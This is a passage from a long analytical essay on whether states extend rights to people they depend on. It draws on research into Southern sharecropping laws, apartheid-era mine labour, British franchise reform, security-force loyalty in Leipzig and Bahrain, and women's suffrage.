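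Industrial employers used the law in a similar way. Until 1875, a British worker who broke his contract committed a crime. Naidu and Yuchtman, in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, find that prosecutions rose when demand for textiles, iron or coal rose. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages grew faster in counties where there had been more prosecutions. Parliament had given many urban workmen the vote eight years before the abolition, so their political power may have mattered more than their usefulness.

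### Keeping sharecroppers in place

Slavery ended in the United States in 1865, but Southern planters still needed people to grow and pick their cotton. Many former slaves became sharecroppers, who farmed part of a planter's land for a year in return for a share of the crop. Planters now had to compete for workers, and some complained that their neighbours were "tampering" with their labour.

White Democrats regained control of the Southern states in the 1870s as federal troops withdrew, and the new governments passed laws to limit this competition. *Contract Rights and Civil Rights*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, lists vagrancy, convict leasing, emigrant agent, contract enforcement and enticement laws among the methods of controlling black labour. Under a vagrancy law, police could arrest a man for having no job, and the authorities could lease him to a private employer as a convict.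 Emigrant agent laws essentially banned recruiters from hiring workers for jobs in other states, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1900, according to *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War* (Bernstein 1996). In the 1920s TIME reported a $500 fine in Greensboro, North Carolina, for "secretly enticing" ten black labourers to take a train to Pennsylvania.

Anti-enticement laws punished employers for hiring workers already under contract. Arkansas set fines of $25 to $500 and could also make the new employer repay whatever the old one had advanced to the worker. In North Carolina, a black worker named John Bridges signed a contract in 1911 and later quit in a dispute over wages. His old employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

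*Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu 2010) estimated how these fines affected workers. Sheriffs enforced many Southern labour laws selectively, which makes the laws' effects hard to measure. But enticement cases usually set one white landlord against another, so the written penalty probably mattered more. Naidu used the work histories of 172 black farm workers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, some of which went back to 1890. A sharecropper had about a 17 per cent chance of moving in a given year, and doubling the average fine from $126 to $252 cut this to 12 per cent. Higher fines also made sharecroppers less likely to move up to renting or owning land.

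Across the Southern states, a 10 per cent increase in the fine lowered farm wages by only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. This probably understates the effect on sharecroppers, because the wage figures are for day labourers, whom the laws rarely covered. Pay also rose less with experience for Black farm workers who had lived under higher fines, perhaps because fewer rival employers had made them offers. The Arkansas evidence is limited because the fine changed only twice in the period, and states may have raised fines for reasons that also affected wages.

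Debt also made it hard to leave. Sharecroppers had little cash before the harvest, so they borrowed food and supplies against their share of the crop. If the crop didn't cover the loan, they began the next year in debt to a landlord or merchant who often kept the only accounts. Alabama law presumed that a worker who took an advance and then quit had committed fraud, until the Supreme Court struck down that rule in 1911. Some landlords held indebted workers by force for decades afterwards.

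Even so, many black Southerners changed employers, and historians disagree about how free the labour market was. The laws could help planters without stopping everyone from leaving, because a planter gained whenever a neighbour decided not to make workers a better offer.

### Losing the vote and the schools

Black men in the South gained the vote soon after slavery ended, because Congress required it and federal troops protected them. In 1876, about three-quarters of those eligible voted in Louisiana and South Carolina, according to *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012). They helped elect Republican governments that taxed property to pay for public schools.

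Jones and Walsh (2024) describe how white Southerners took the vote away in two stages. In the first, they used political manipulation and methods outside the law, and black turnout fell most during this stage. In the second, they used poll taxes and literacy tests. A poll tax was no more than $2, but a voter had to pay it six to nine months before the election, and in some states he also owed it for every earlier year he had lived there. The literacy tests usually required people to read part of a constitution before they could register.

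Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where farming and racial attitudes were probably similar but voting laws differed. Each poll tax or literacy test lowered total turnout by 8 to 22 per cent. The number of teachers per black child fell by 10 to 23 per cent, but did not change significantly for white children. Farmland became 3.5 per cent more valuable, even though the black population fell by about 4 per cent. Naidu calculates from these changes that black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 per cent.

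Planters on both sides of a border needed much the same work, so a difference in need can't easily explain why black schools got worse on one side. Losing the vote is a better explanation, though states passed other discriminatory laws in the same period. The result for black schools also just misses significance at the 10 per cent level once Naidu controls for other voting restrictions, such as the secret ballot, which made voting harder for people who couldn't read. The effect on land is about half as large, and not significant, when the comparison covers all Southern counties instead of only those along the borders.

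Poor schools then made it easier to keep black people from voting. Anderson and Bolden (2020), in *Voter Suppression and Literacy Tests*, report that during the Second World War Louisiana still spent almost four times as much on each white elementary pupil as on each black one. They argue that literacy tests worked so well partly because states had deliberately underfunded black schools.

The need for workers somewhat limited how badly states treated black children. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that threats to black schools would drive people away and cause "a complication of the labor problem". The economist Robert Margo found that black families moved in search of better schools, and that this led local governments to provide some education for people who couldn't vote. Their leverage came from being able to leave, and it grew during the First World War, when northern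 factories could no longer hire many European immigrants and recruited black Southerners instead. About six million left the South between then and 1970, and in the North they could vote.

### Land, passes and mine wages

South African mine owners had the problem that Domar described. The gold mines around Johannesburg needed huge numbers of workers to dig low-grade ore, but many African families could live by farming and had little reason to work in them. The Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans, who were about two-thirds of the population, from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered roughly 7 per cent of the country. A 1936 law allowed the reserves to grow to about 13 per cent. White farmers also wanted the 1913 Act, because it helped them turn independent tenants into labourers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, taking away the land lowered what a worker could earn elsewhere.

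South Africa's pass laws controlled where Africans could live and work. A man whose papers weren't in order risked jail or removal to a reserve. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under these laws between 1916 and 1984. The mining companies avoided competing for workers by recruiting through joint organisations and agreeing on a maximum average wage. They also brought in men from Mozambique, Malawi and Lesotho, much as Gulf employers now recruit in Asia. According to the economist Francis Wilson, black miners' real wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911. White miners earned about 12 times as much as black miners in 1911 and about 20 times as much in 1969.

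In South Africa, a colour bar kept black miners out of skilled jobs. Mine owners wanted to relax it because they could pay black workers less for the same job. When they tried in 1922, white miners went on strike and some took up arms. The army crushed the revolt, and about 200 people died. But white miners could vote, and two years later they helped vote the government out. The new government strengthened the colour bar by law in 1926. Being useful to their employers didn't get black miners better jobs, because white voters opposed it. Some African men in the Cape could vote too, but in 1936 parliament removed them from the common electoral roll.

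### Did apartheid serve business?

After 1948 the National Party extended these controls into apartheid, a system that classified everyone by race and restricted where they could live, study and work. In a 1972 article, *Capitalism and Cheap Labour-Power in South Africa*, the sociologist Harold Wolpe argued that apartheid served employers' need for cheap labour.

Wolpe argued that mines could pay migrant workers less because their families stayed behind in the reserves and grew some of their own food. Suppose a family needs 100 a year to live. If it grows food worth 40, a mine can pay the husband 60. But the reserves were overcrowded and their soil was wearing out. Once the family can grow only 10, the mine must pay 90 or face workers who can't support their families. Wolpe saw apartheid as a way for the state to keep wages low by force when the reserves could no longer subsidize them. In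 1946, two years before apartheid began, at least 60,000 black miners had gone on strike for higher pay. Police drove them back to work within a week and killed at least nine of them.

Merle Lipton's *Capitalism and Apartheid* (1985) argues that apartheid suited some businesses better than others. Mines and farms wanted plenty of unskilled workers and long supported the controls. Factories and shops wanted trained workers who would stay for years, and customers with money to spend. As manufacturing grew and skilled white workers ran short, the colour bar and the pass laws became more expensive for these firms. By the 1970s many mine owners and some farmers wanted changes too. On Lipton's account, white workers and officials kept apartheid going because their jobs and status depended on it.

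Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model gives Lipton some support. In the model, a coerced worker has little reason to learn skills that make him more valuable to his current employer, because that employer would then use more force on him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore expect coercion to be less common in work that requires such skills.

Wolpe explains the earlier period better, and his argument still fits much of the 1960s, when the economy grew by nearly 6 per cent a year under severe repression. Lipton better explains why business support for apartheid weakened later. But many firms that complained about the colour bar were slow to demand votes for black people. A factory owner who needed a trained machinist might want him to live nearby with his family, but had no obvious reason to want him to vote.

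### Strikes and the end of apartheid

In January 1973 about 2,000 workers at a Durban brick factory stopped work and demanded higher pay. African workers had almost no legal right to strike, and police had often arrested strike leaders, so these workers refused to choose leaders. By the end of March more than 60,000 people in and around the city had gone on strike. Most won only small increases, but there were few arrests, and many employers negotiated with workers who would have been hard to replace all at once.

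The mines were also losing their easy supply of replacements. About four in five black miners came from abroad in 1973. In 1974 Malawi stopped sending men after a plane crash killed more than 70 of its miners, and in 1975 Mozambique became independent under a government hostile to South Africa. The mines had to recruit more men at home, and a soaring gold price gave them the money to do it. Black miners' real wages more than doubled between 1972 and 1976, after sixty years without growth. The greater need for workers led to better pay, but not to political rights.

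The government first encouraged factory committees as a substitute for black unions. In 1977 it appointed a commission under Nic Wiehahn, a professor of labour law, which concluded that black unions were growing anyway and that the state could control them better if it recognised them. African workers could join registered unions from 1979. The largest new federation, the Congress of South African Trade Unions, started in 1985 with about 450,000 members. Two years later, about 300,000 miners went on strike for three weeks and lost. Their employers dismissed around 50,000 of them and barely improved the pay offer.

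In *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), the political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood argues that strikes could change the political system even when they failed to raise wages. In her account, years of strikes and protests reduced the profits that businesses expected to make under apartheid. As companies invested less, fixed investment fell from over a quarter of national income in the early 1980s to about a sixth in the early 1990s. Business leaders also began to press for negotiations, and in September 1985 a group of executives flew to Zambia to meet the exiled leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement.

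Wood's account fits the earlier formula in which an elite accepts democracy when *R*, its expected loss, is less than *C*, the cost of repression. Unrest raised *C*. *R* fell because most large firms no longer needed coerced labour to make a profit, and because the negotiators agreed on a constitution that protected property. Unemployed young people, who had no labour to withhold, also helped raise *C* by taking a large part in the township uprising that began in 1984. Their role supports the view that fear of revolt mattered as well as the need for workers.

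The South African government also faced foreign pressure. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other banks stopped renewing loans to South African borrowers, and the currency fell sharply. The banks acted largely because the uprising inside the country made it look risky. The United States Congress banned new investment and many imports in October 1986. Sanctions probably made white rule harder to sustain, but they can't explain the recognition of black unions in 1979, and the government abolished the pass laws a few months before Congress acted.

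The end of the Cold War helps explain why the government moved so quickly in 1990. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC that February, three months after the Berlin Wall opened. He later said the collapse of communism had made this less risky, since the ANC could no longer rely on Soviet support. But officials had been talking secretly to Nelson Mandela, the ANC's imprisoned leader, since the mid-1980s. South Africans of all races voted together for the first time in April 1994.

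By then the mines had depended on black workers for about a century. These workers gained real leverage only when they became harder to replace and could act together through unions.

### American civil rights laws

Black Southerners won legal equality without strikes on that scale. Planters also needed them less by then, since machines picked most of the cotton by 1964. The Civil Rights Act of that year banned segregation in restaurants and hotels and discrimination by larger employers. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in much of the South and let the federal government send officials there to register voters.

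The need for labour had helped Black workers win an earlier concession. In 1941, as factories prepared for war, the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass march on Washington. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by banning racial discrimination in the defence industry, though enforcement was weak.

In the campaigns of the 1950s and 1960s, people more often withheld their money than their labour. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers, boycotted the buses for over a year from December 1955. The bus company lost a lot of money, but segregation on the buses ended only after a Supreme Court ruling. In Greensboro in 1960, sit-ins and a boycott cost a Woolworth's store about $200,000 before it agreed to serve black customers at its lunch counter. Merchants in Birmingham, Alabama, agreed to desegregate in May 1963, after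 a boycott and after police had turned dogs and fire hoses on young demonstrators.

These businesses gave in partly because they needed black customers, so the boycotts support the dependence claim if it covers spending as well as work. But shopkeepers couldn't give anyone the vote, and black workers in the countryside were often too dependent on their employers to demand it. In 1962 Fannie Lou Hamer tried to register to vote in Mississippi, and the owner of the plantation where she had worked for 18 years made her leave the same day.

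Most Southern politicians opposed these rights, and only one of the 21 Southern Democrats in the Senate voted for the 1964 Act. It passed because most members from the rest of the country supported it, and some of them relied on black voters whose families had left the South. Protest best explains the timing. President John F. Kennedy had moved cautiously on civil rights, but he proposed the bill a month after the Birmingham agreement. President Lyndon Johnson sent the voting rights bill to Congress ten days after state troopers beat marchers in Selma, Alabama, in March 1965.

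The historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that the federal government also worried about the country's image abroad. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in Africa and Asia, and pictures of police attacking black citizens embarrassed it. As early as 1952, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was damaging foreign relations. This concern made presidents more willing to act, but it had existed for nearly two decades by 1964, so it can't explain the timing on its own. The concern also gave them a reason to make symbolic gestures instead of enforcing rights.

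Federal enforcement quickly changed who could vote. In Mississippi, about 7 per cent of black adults were registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60 per cent were registered by late 1967.

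## Fear of revolt and the need for obedient soldiers

Black Southerners regained the vote after protest forced the federal government to act, at a time when planters needed their labour less than before. Fear of revolt is the main rival to the claim that states serve citizens because they need them, and it could also explain many other extensions of the vote.

### Why a frightened elite would offer votes instead of money

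Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why an elite that fears a revolt might have to offer people the vote instead of money. In their model, the poor usually can't revolt, but occasionally something like an economic slump gives them a chance. The elite can respond by taxing itself and handing out the money, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger has passed.

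Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country produces 100 units of income a year and the poor receive 40 of them. A revolt is possible in one year out of five. It would destroy part of the country's wealth, but the poor would then have 70 a year for good and the elite would have nothing. The most the elite could offer while keeping power is all 100 units in each threatening year and the usual 40 in the others. On average, the poor would get

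0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52.

The offer is slightly better than this average because the first payment comes at once. If δ is again the weight people put on any year relative to the one before, the offer is worth as much as a steady income of

(1 − δ) × 100 + δ × 52.

With δ = 0.9 this comes to 56.8, so the poor would still rather revolt and have 70. They would take the money only if they were very impatient, with δ below 0.625. The elite can prevent the revolt by giving the poor the vote, provided the poor expect to vote themselves at least 70 a year. The elite then keeps up to 30, whereas a revolt would leave it with nothing.

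The model also implies that people who pose a constant threat are less likely to get the vote. If a revolt were possible every second year, the elite's offer would be worth 73 with δ = 0.9, and the poor would accept it because they could soon threaten the elite again. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, introduced social insurance without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. The German case fits loosely, since German men could already vote for the Reichstag. There is better evidence from Russia, where Paul Castañeda Dower and three colleagues found in 2018 that peasants got less representation in the local assemblies of 1864 in districts where they had rebelled more often. The exact conditions for the model's result are still under discussion. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the relevant proposition,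 and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

The argument holds only if the elite cannot take the vote back. But France's Second Republic took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after a revolution had won it for them.

### The Reform Act of 1832

Before the Reform Act of 1832, no more than 3 per cent of England's population could vote. Manchester and Birmingham had no members of Parliament of their own, while Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had 232 inhabitants and two members. The Act moved seats to the growing cities and gave the vote to townsmen who occupied property worth £10 a year and to some better-off tenant farmers. Even then, only 4 to 6 per cent of the population could vote.

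Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister who introduced the reform, told the House of Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This isn't strong evidence of his motive, because a minister persuading nervous landowners had good reason to mention revolution whether or not he expected one.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear changed votes. From August 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing much of their winter work. They often sent threats signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Nearly all the Swing riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election was effectively a referendum on the reform bill. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's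 244 constituencies.

Each additional riot nearby raised the share of a constituency's seats that reformers won by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier support for the Whigs and other differences. Reformers did 5.2 points better in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots nearby than in the quarter with the fewest. Across England, their share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but at 0.47 points per riot, the average constituency's 9.5 nearby riots account for only about 4.5 points, or a third of the rise. Their other methods give estimates two to five times as large.

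Two checks support their interpretation. Places that later had riots had not been unusually favourable to reformers in 1830, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference. The riots also spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so a constituency's exposure depended partly on its travel time from Sevenoaks.

The rioters gained very little, and they still could not vote after the Act. The Whig government sent troops to stop them, and the courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. If so, fear of the labourers helped property owners get the vote. This doesn't fit the basic version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which extending the vote makes the elite's promise credible only if the poor become the majority of voters. It doesn't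 support the dependence claim either, because farmers still needed these men at harvest time.

Members of Parliament responded differently from voters. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* studies the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. Riots in the countryside had no visible influence on how members voted, perhaps because most of them didn't live in the places they represented. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful campaigning had more. Members from counties that stood to gain seats were also more likely to support the bill. Aidt and Franck's earlier article on the same reform, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, concludes that the threat of revolution may have won over reluctant Whigs but did not soften Tory opposition.

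The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and Grey resigned the following May when the king would not help him overcome the Lords' opposition. Riots broke out in the Midlands and the North. Middle-class reformers threatened to stop paying taxes and urged people to exchange their banknotes for gold, which cost the Bank of England more than £1 million in a few days. The king gave in and promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. The government needed these reformers' money and they could withhold it, so the dependence claim explains part of what happened in May 1832, but only for people with property.

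### Politicians who had other reasons

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the elite might have wanted more voters even without any threat of revolt, because a larger electorate changes how politicians win elections. Suppose a politician has £100 to spend and 100 people can vote. He can win by giving 51 of them nearly £2 each. Clean water would also cost £100 and be worth £1.50 to each person, but those 51 prefer the cash. If 200 people can vote, he needs 101 supporters and can offer them less than £1 each, so he does better by promising clean water. The original voters gain too, because they could previously expect only £1 on average, since nobody knew who would be among the favoured 51.

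This theory suits crowded industrial towns, where dirty water put everybody at risk. It explains 1832 less convincingly, because most towns spent heavily on water and sewers only decades later. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta also found that spending on these services in English and Welsh towns fell and then rose as more people gained the local vote. Middle-class ratepayers, who had to pay for the sewers, often wanted lower taxes.

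Competition between parties matters more for the Reform Act of 1867. In 1866 the Liberal government introduced a bill to give some working men the vote, but the Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated it. That July a crowd broke into Hyde Park in London after the authorities closed it to a reform meeting. The next year a Conservative minority government passed a more radical bill than the one its party had helped to defeat. The act increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made working-class men the majority of voters in towns.

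Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the Conservatives extended the franchise to win votes. The number of voters rose by 145 per cent in the towns but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the party was strongest, and the party lost the 1868 election. But the Conservatives may have miscalculated, and they did protect themselves by limiting how many seats moved from counties to towns. Party rivalry seems the best explanation for why the law went so far, since each side wanted to write it before the other could. The agitation for reform explains why both sides expected some law to pass.

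Large crowds had failed before. In 1842 more than three million people signed a petition from the Chartists, a mainly working-class movement that wanted all men to have the vote, and Parliament refused to consider it. When the Chartists gathered in London in April 1848, the government brought in troops and enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers as special constables. Many of the Chartists were factory workers and miners in the world's leading industrial economy, so being useful and numerous was not enough to win them the vote. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a Democratic Audit column by Aidt, Jensen and others, quotes a similar objection, that most cases include large demonstrations that brought no obvious reform.

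### Revolutions in other countries

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, measured how fear of revolution affected men's voting rights in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They counted major revolutions in other countries, because a revolution in France could frighten the king of Denmark without making Danish workers any more useful to him. They usually gave more weight to revolutions that were nearby or in places with a related language.

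In twelve western European countries, an additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an immediate increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. If there were an additional revolution every year, the estimated long-run increase would be about 30 points. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, an additional revolution raised the odds of extending the vote by 75 per cent. For a country with a 3 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year, that would mean a chance of about 5 per cent.

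The order of events supports Aidt and Jensen. In the revolutionary waves of 1820, 1830 and 1848, reforms in other countries came after the revolutions, except in Switzerland. Denmark's king promised reform in March 1848, as news of one uprising after another reached Copenhagen. Fear also helps explain reform in Sweden, where war service can't be the explanation because the country was neutral. Swedish Conservatives blocked equal suffrage in 1917. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, they accepted it after November 1918, when revolution had reached Germany and they saw the protests at home as a revolutionary threat.

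A foreign revolution can also spread ideas and encourage reformers who pose no threat. Aidt and Jensen tried to allow for this by including the number of prominent liberal writers in each country, and the estimate barely changed. It became less precise when they allowed for anything that affected every country in the same year. They also found some evidence that war led to reform. Fear was therefore probably one cause among several, but their study is among the best evidence that fear could change voting rights when the need for people stayed the same.

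In Aidt and Jensen's model, the elite can also use force, and does so if it would lose less from repression than from democracy. This is the comparison between *R* and *C* in the earlier formula. How much the elite would lose from repression depends heavily on whether soldiers and police obey.

### Leipzig in October 1989

Let *K* be the ordinary cost of sending in troops, *p* the chance that they obey, and *L* what the elite loses if they refuse. Then

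*C* = *K* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

With *K* = 10 and *L* = 300, an elite that is 95 per cent sure its troops will obey faces an expected loss of 25 from using them. If it is only 70 per cent sure, the expected loss is 100. An elite that would lose 60 under democracy would send in the troops in the first case and accept democracy in the second. A ruler who isn't sure his soldiers would obey may therefore make concessions even if none of them has refused an order.

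This may be what happened in Leipzig, East Germany, on 9 October 1989. Protesters had been marching there on Mondays, and the authorities planned to stop them with thousands of police, soldiers and factory militia members. Hospitals prepared for casualties. Three days earlier, a local newspaper had published a letter from a militia commander threatening to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. About 70,000 people marched anyway, far more than before.

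Six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three Communist Party officials, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, called Berlin but got no clear order. He told his forces to pull back unless protesters attacked them, and the march passed peacefully. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, lost his position nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened in November.

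Some militia members had refused to report for duty, and many of the police and conscripts could have had friends in the crowd. But nobody ordered them to shoot, so we don't know how many would have obeyed. The size of the march and the confusion in Berlin may have mattered as much as doubts about the troops.

East Germany's leaders had also lost the Soviet military support that had saved them in 1953. In June of that year, strikes over higher work quotas turned into a national uprising, and Soviet tanks crushed it after the local police lost control. In 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The state needed its workers in both years, but it was much less able to use force against them in 1989.

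### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain's rulers faced less risk that their forces would side with protesters. The royal family is Sunni, most citizens are Shia, and the police and army largely exclude Shia men. The government fills many police and army posts with Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. These recruits had few relatives among the protesters and depended on the government for their jobs and often for their right to stay in the country.

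In February 2011 protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Bahrain's capital and demanded political reform. Police cleared it at night and killed four people. The protesters soon returned, and a large part of the country's citizens joined some of the marches that followed. Bahrain's security forces did not split, and in mid-March, after about 1,500 soldiers and police arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, they cleared the roundabout for good. An independent commission appointed by the king counted 35 deaths linked to the unrest by mid-April.

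Trade unions had called a general strike. Employers responded by dismissing more than 4,000 workers, many of whom later got their jobs back. The strike did little to force concessions from a government that had oil income, many foreign workers and a rich neighbour willing to help.

We can't tell how much the foreign recruits mattered on their own. Sunni Bahrainis in the forces also stayed loyal, and many feared what a Shia-led government would do to them. Saudi support would have made anyone less willing to change sides. But Bahrain shows that a ruler can keep control of a large and determined population without relying on most of it for soldiers.

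### When soldiers change sides

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compare 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence. They report that 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They think one reason is that unarmed movements attract more people, including relatives and friends of soldiers and officials. Movements were much more likely to succeed when some of the security forces stopped supporting the government.

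This link probably makes defection look more important than it is, because soldiers have good reason to leave a government that is about to fall anyway. Researchers also can't observe protests that people never started because they expected soldiers to shoot.

Nonviolent movements have become less successful. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reports that 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, and about 8 per cent succeeded. Governments have learned from earlier uprisings how to divide movements and keep their own supporters loyal. Movements have also become smaller. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth thinks recent movements have relied too much on marches and too little on general strikes and other forms of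 non-cooperation, which put more pressure on a government. If she is right, protest works better when protesters can also withhold their labour or cooperation.

Soldiers who abandon a ruler may also act in their own interest. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32 and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. This suggests that most dictators have more to fear from officers than from crowds, and so have more reason to look after officers than the public.

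Egypt's army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak from mass protests in February 2011. In July 2013 it overthrew his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. The next month security forces broke up a protest camp in Cairo and killed at least 817 people, according to Human Rights Watch. The army relied on conscripts in both years, so conscription did not guarantee that it would protect protesters.

### Being feared without being needed

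The labourers of 1830 still alarmed voters while losing part of their work to machines. Fear is therefore a separate cause of concessions, and the effect of foreign revolutions is difficult to explain without it. But the people who cause the fear may not benefit from the concessions.

Citizens' ability to threaten a government also depends partly on being needed. A strike is dangerous because someone needs the work, and a march is dangerous partly because the ruler needs other people to stop it. Even citizens with no economic value have some protection if those people are recruited from their own families, but they lose much of that protection if the ruler can rely on outsiders, a favoured minority or perhaps machines. Losing their jobs would weaken citizens' position, but they would be in far more danger if the ruler also stopped needing them, or anyone close to them, to enforce his orders.

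## Women's suffrage and British abolition as tests of ideas and imitation

Women have always done much of the work that states depend on, and they have borne and raised every soldier. Yet before 1893 no self-governing country let women vote in national elections, and few governments feared that women would revolt. The British Parliament ruled hundreds of thousands of enslaved people in the Caribbean, whose labour made the colonies valuable but who had no say in how they were governed. Both groups eventually gained rights, and it is hard to find a sudden rise in their usefulness that would explain the timing. Another explanation is that people came to believe the old rules were wrong and organised to change them, and that other countries then copied the result.

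Unlike the dependence claim, this explanation predicts that states will extend rights to people whose usefulness to them hasn't changed. Countries should also adopt these rights in clusters, following their neighbours or the great powers, regardless of their own need for soldiers and workers. And some people should be willing to pay for reforms that bring them no material benefit.

### Four countries

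| Country | Women gained the national vote | War | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1893 | At peace | The upper house, which agreed by two votes |
| Britain | 1918 for many over 30, 1928 on equal terms | At war in 1918, at peace in 1928 | Party leaders |
| France | 1944 | Under occupation | The Senate, until the republic fell in 1940 |
| Switzerland | 1971 | At peace, and neutral in both world wars | Male voters in a referendum |

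New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no war service to reward. The Women's Christian Temperance Union, which began in the United States, led the campaign, and nearly 32,000 women signed that year's petitions, almost a quarter of the colony's adult European women. The premier, Richard Seddon, wanted the bill to fail and pressed a member of his own party in the upper house to change his vote. This so annoyed two opposition members that they voted for the bill, which passed by 20 votes to 18.

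H. H. Asquith, who had opposed women's suffrage as British prime minister, told the Commons in 1917 that women's war work had changed his mind. But the 1918 Act left out every woman under 30, including the many who had worked in munitions factories. Politicians set the age limit partly to stop women from outnumbering men on the electoral register. A Conservative government gave younger women the vote in 1928, ten years after the munitions factories had stopped needing them.

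French women did the same kinds of work between 1914 and 1918. In 1919 the Chamber of Deputies voted 329 to 95 to enfranchise them, but the Senate rejected the bill in 1922 and blocked later ones. Many senators belonged to the anticlerical Radical party and feared that women would vote as their priests told them. The Senate lost its power when the republic collapsed in 1940, and Charles de Gaulle's committee in Algiers gave women the vote by decree in April 1944.

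In Switzerland, men had to approve women's suffrage in a referendum. Two-thirds of them voted against it in 1959, and two-thirds voted for it in 1971. The state's need for women had not obviously changed in those 12 years, and when Swiss employers ran short of workers in the 1960s, they recruited heavily abroad. But Switzerland had become an embarrassing exception. In 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exemption for its male-only elections, and women's organisations used the proposal to attack the exclusion of women from voting.

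Women were useful to all four states for decades before they could vote, so usefulness explains little about the order in which these states granted suffrage. The obstacles to reform explain more. In France, a majority of the lower house supported women's suffrage in 1919, but women didn't get the vote for another 25 years because the upper house could block it.

### War work and votes to be won

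The best statistical evidence for the dependence claim comes from *War and the political zeitgeist* (Hicks 2013). It finds that countries that fought external wars in the twentieth century were more than twice as likely to enfranchise women afterwards, even after controlling for other common explanations. We would expect this result if women's wartime work made governments more dependent on them.

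War also changes who governs. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* points out that the collapse of empires after both world wars produced new states, and that civil wars and revolutions have often been followed by wider political rights for women. A new state has to write rules about who can vote, and its founders in 1919 or 1945 did not have to persuade an existing senate. Many of the extensions that followed wars came after the same two wars, so there are fewer independent cases than the number of countries suggests. Ingesson and colleagues also found no link between conscription and extending the vote to women alone, although we would expect one if war service were the main cause.

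The United States offers a direct test of how far wartime need could move politicians. By the end of the First World War, 77 per cent of manufacturers in a government survey rated women's work at least as satisfactory as men's, according to Arnsbarger (2023), and 15 states gave women full or presidential voting rights between 1917 and 1919. But in September 1918, President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate that women's suffrage was vital to winning the war, and the Senate voted the amendment down the next day. It passed in 1919, after the war had ended and a newly elected Congress had taken office.

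Fear does not explain the American case any better. *Men, Women, and the Ballot* (Braun and Kvasnicka, 2010) observes that women neither took the vote by force nor won it under an imminent threat of unrest, which is hard to reconcile with the leading economic theories of suffrage. Britain is less clear, since suffragettes had smashed windows and burned buildings before the war and might have started again. The paper instead examines the ratio of men to women, which was very high in the western territories and states that gave women the vote early. Scarcity can support either explanation, because enfranchising women where they were few took little power from men, but it might also have attracted more women to settle there, which would be a kind of need.

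Party competition is a stronger rival to the idea that beliefs won women the vote. Teele (2020) argues that in the largest group of countries, electoral politics and women's activism decided when women got the vote. She argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians support the reform when they need more votes and expect women to vote for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party has the support of 48 per cent of men and expects to get 54 per cent of women. If equal numbers of men and women vote, it wins with 51 per cent. A party that has the support of 60 per cent of men has no reason to take the risk. The French Radicals made this calculation and decided that they would lose seats if women could vote.

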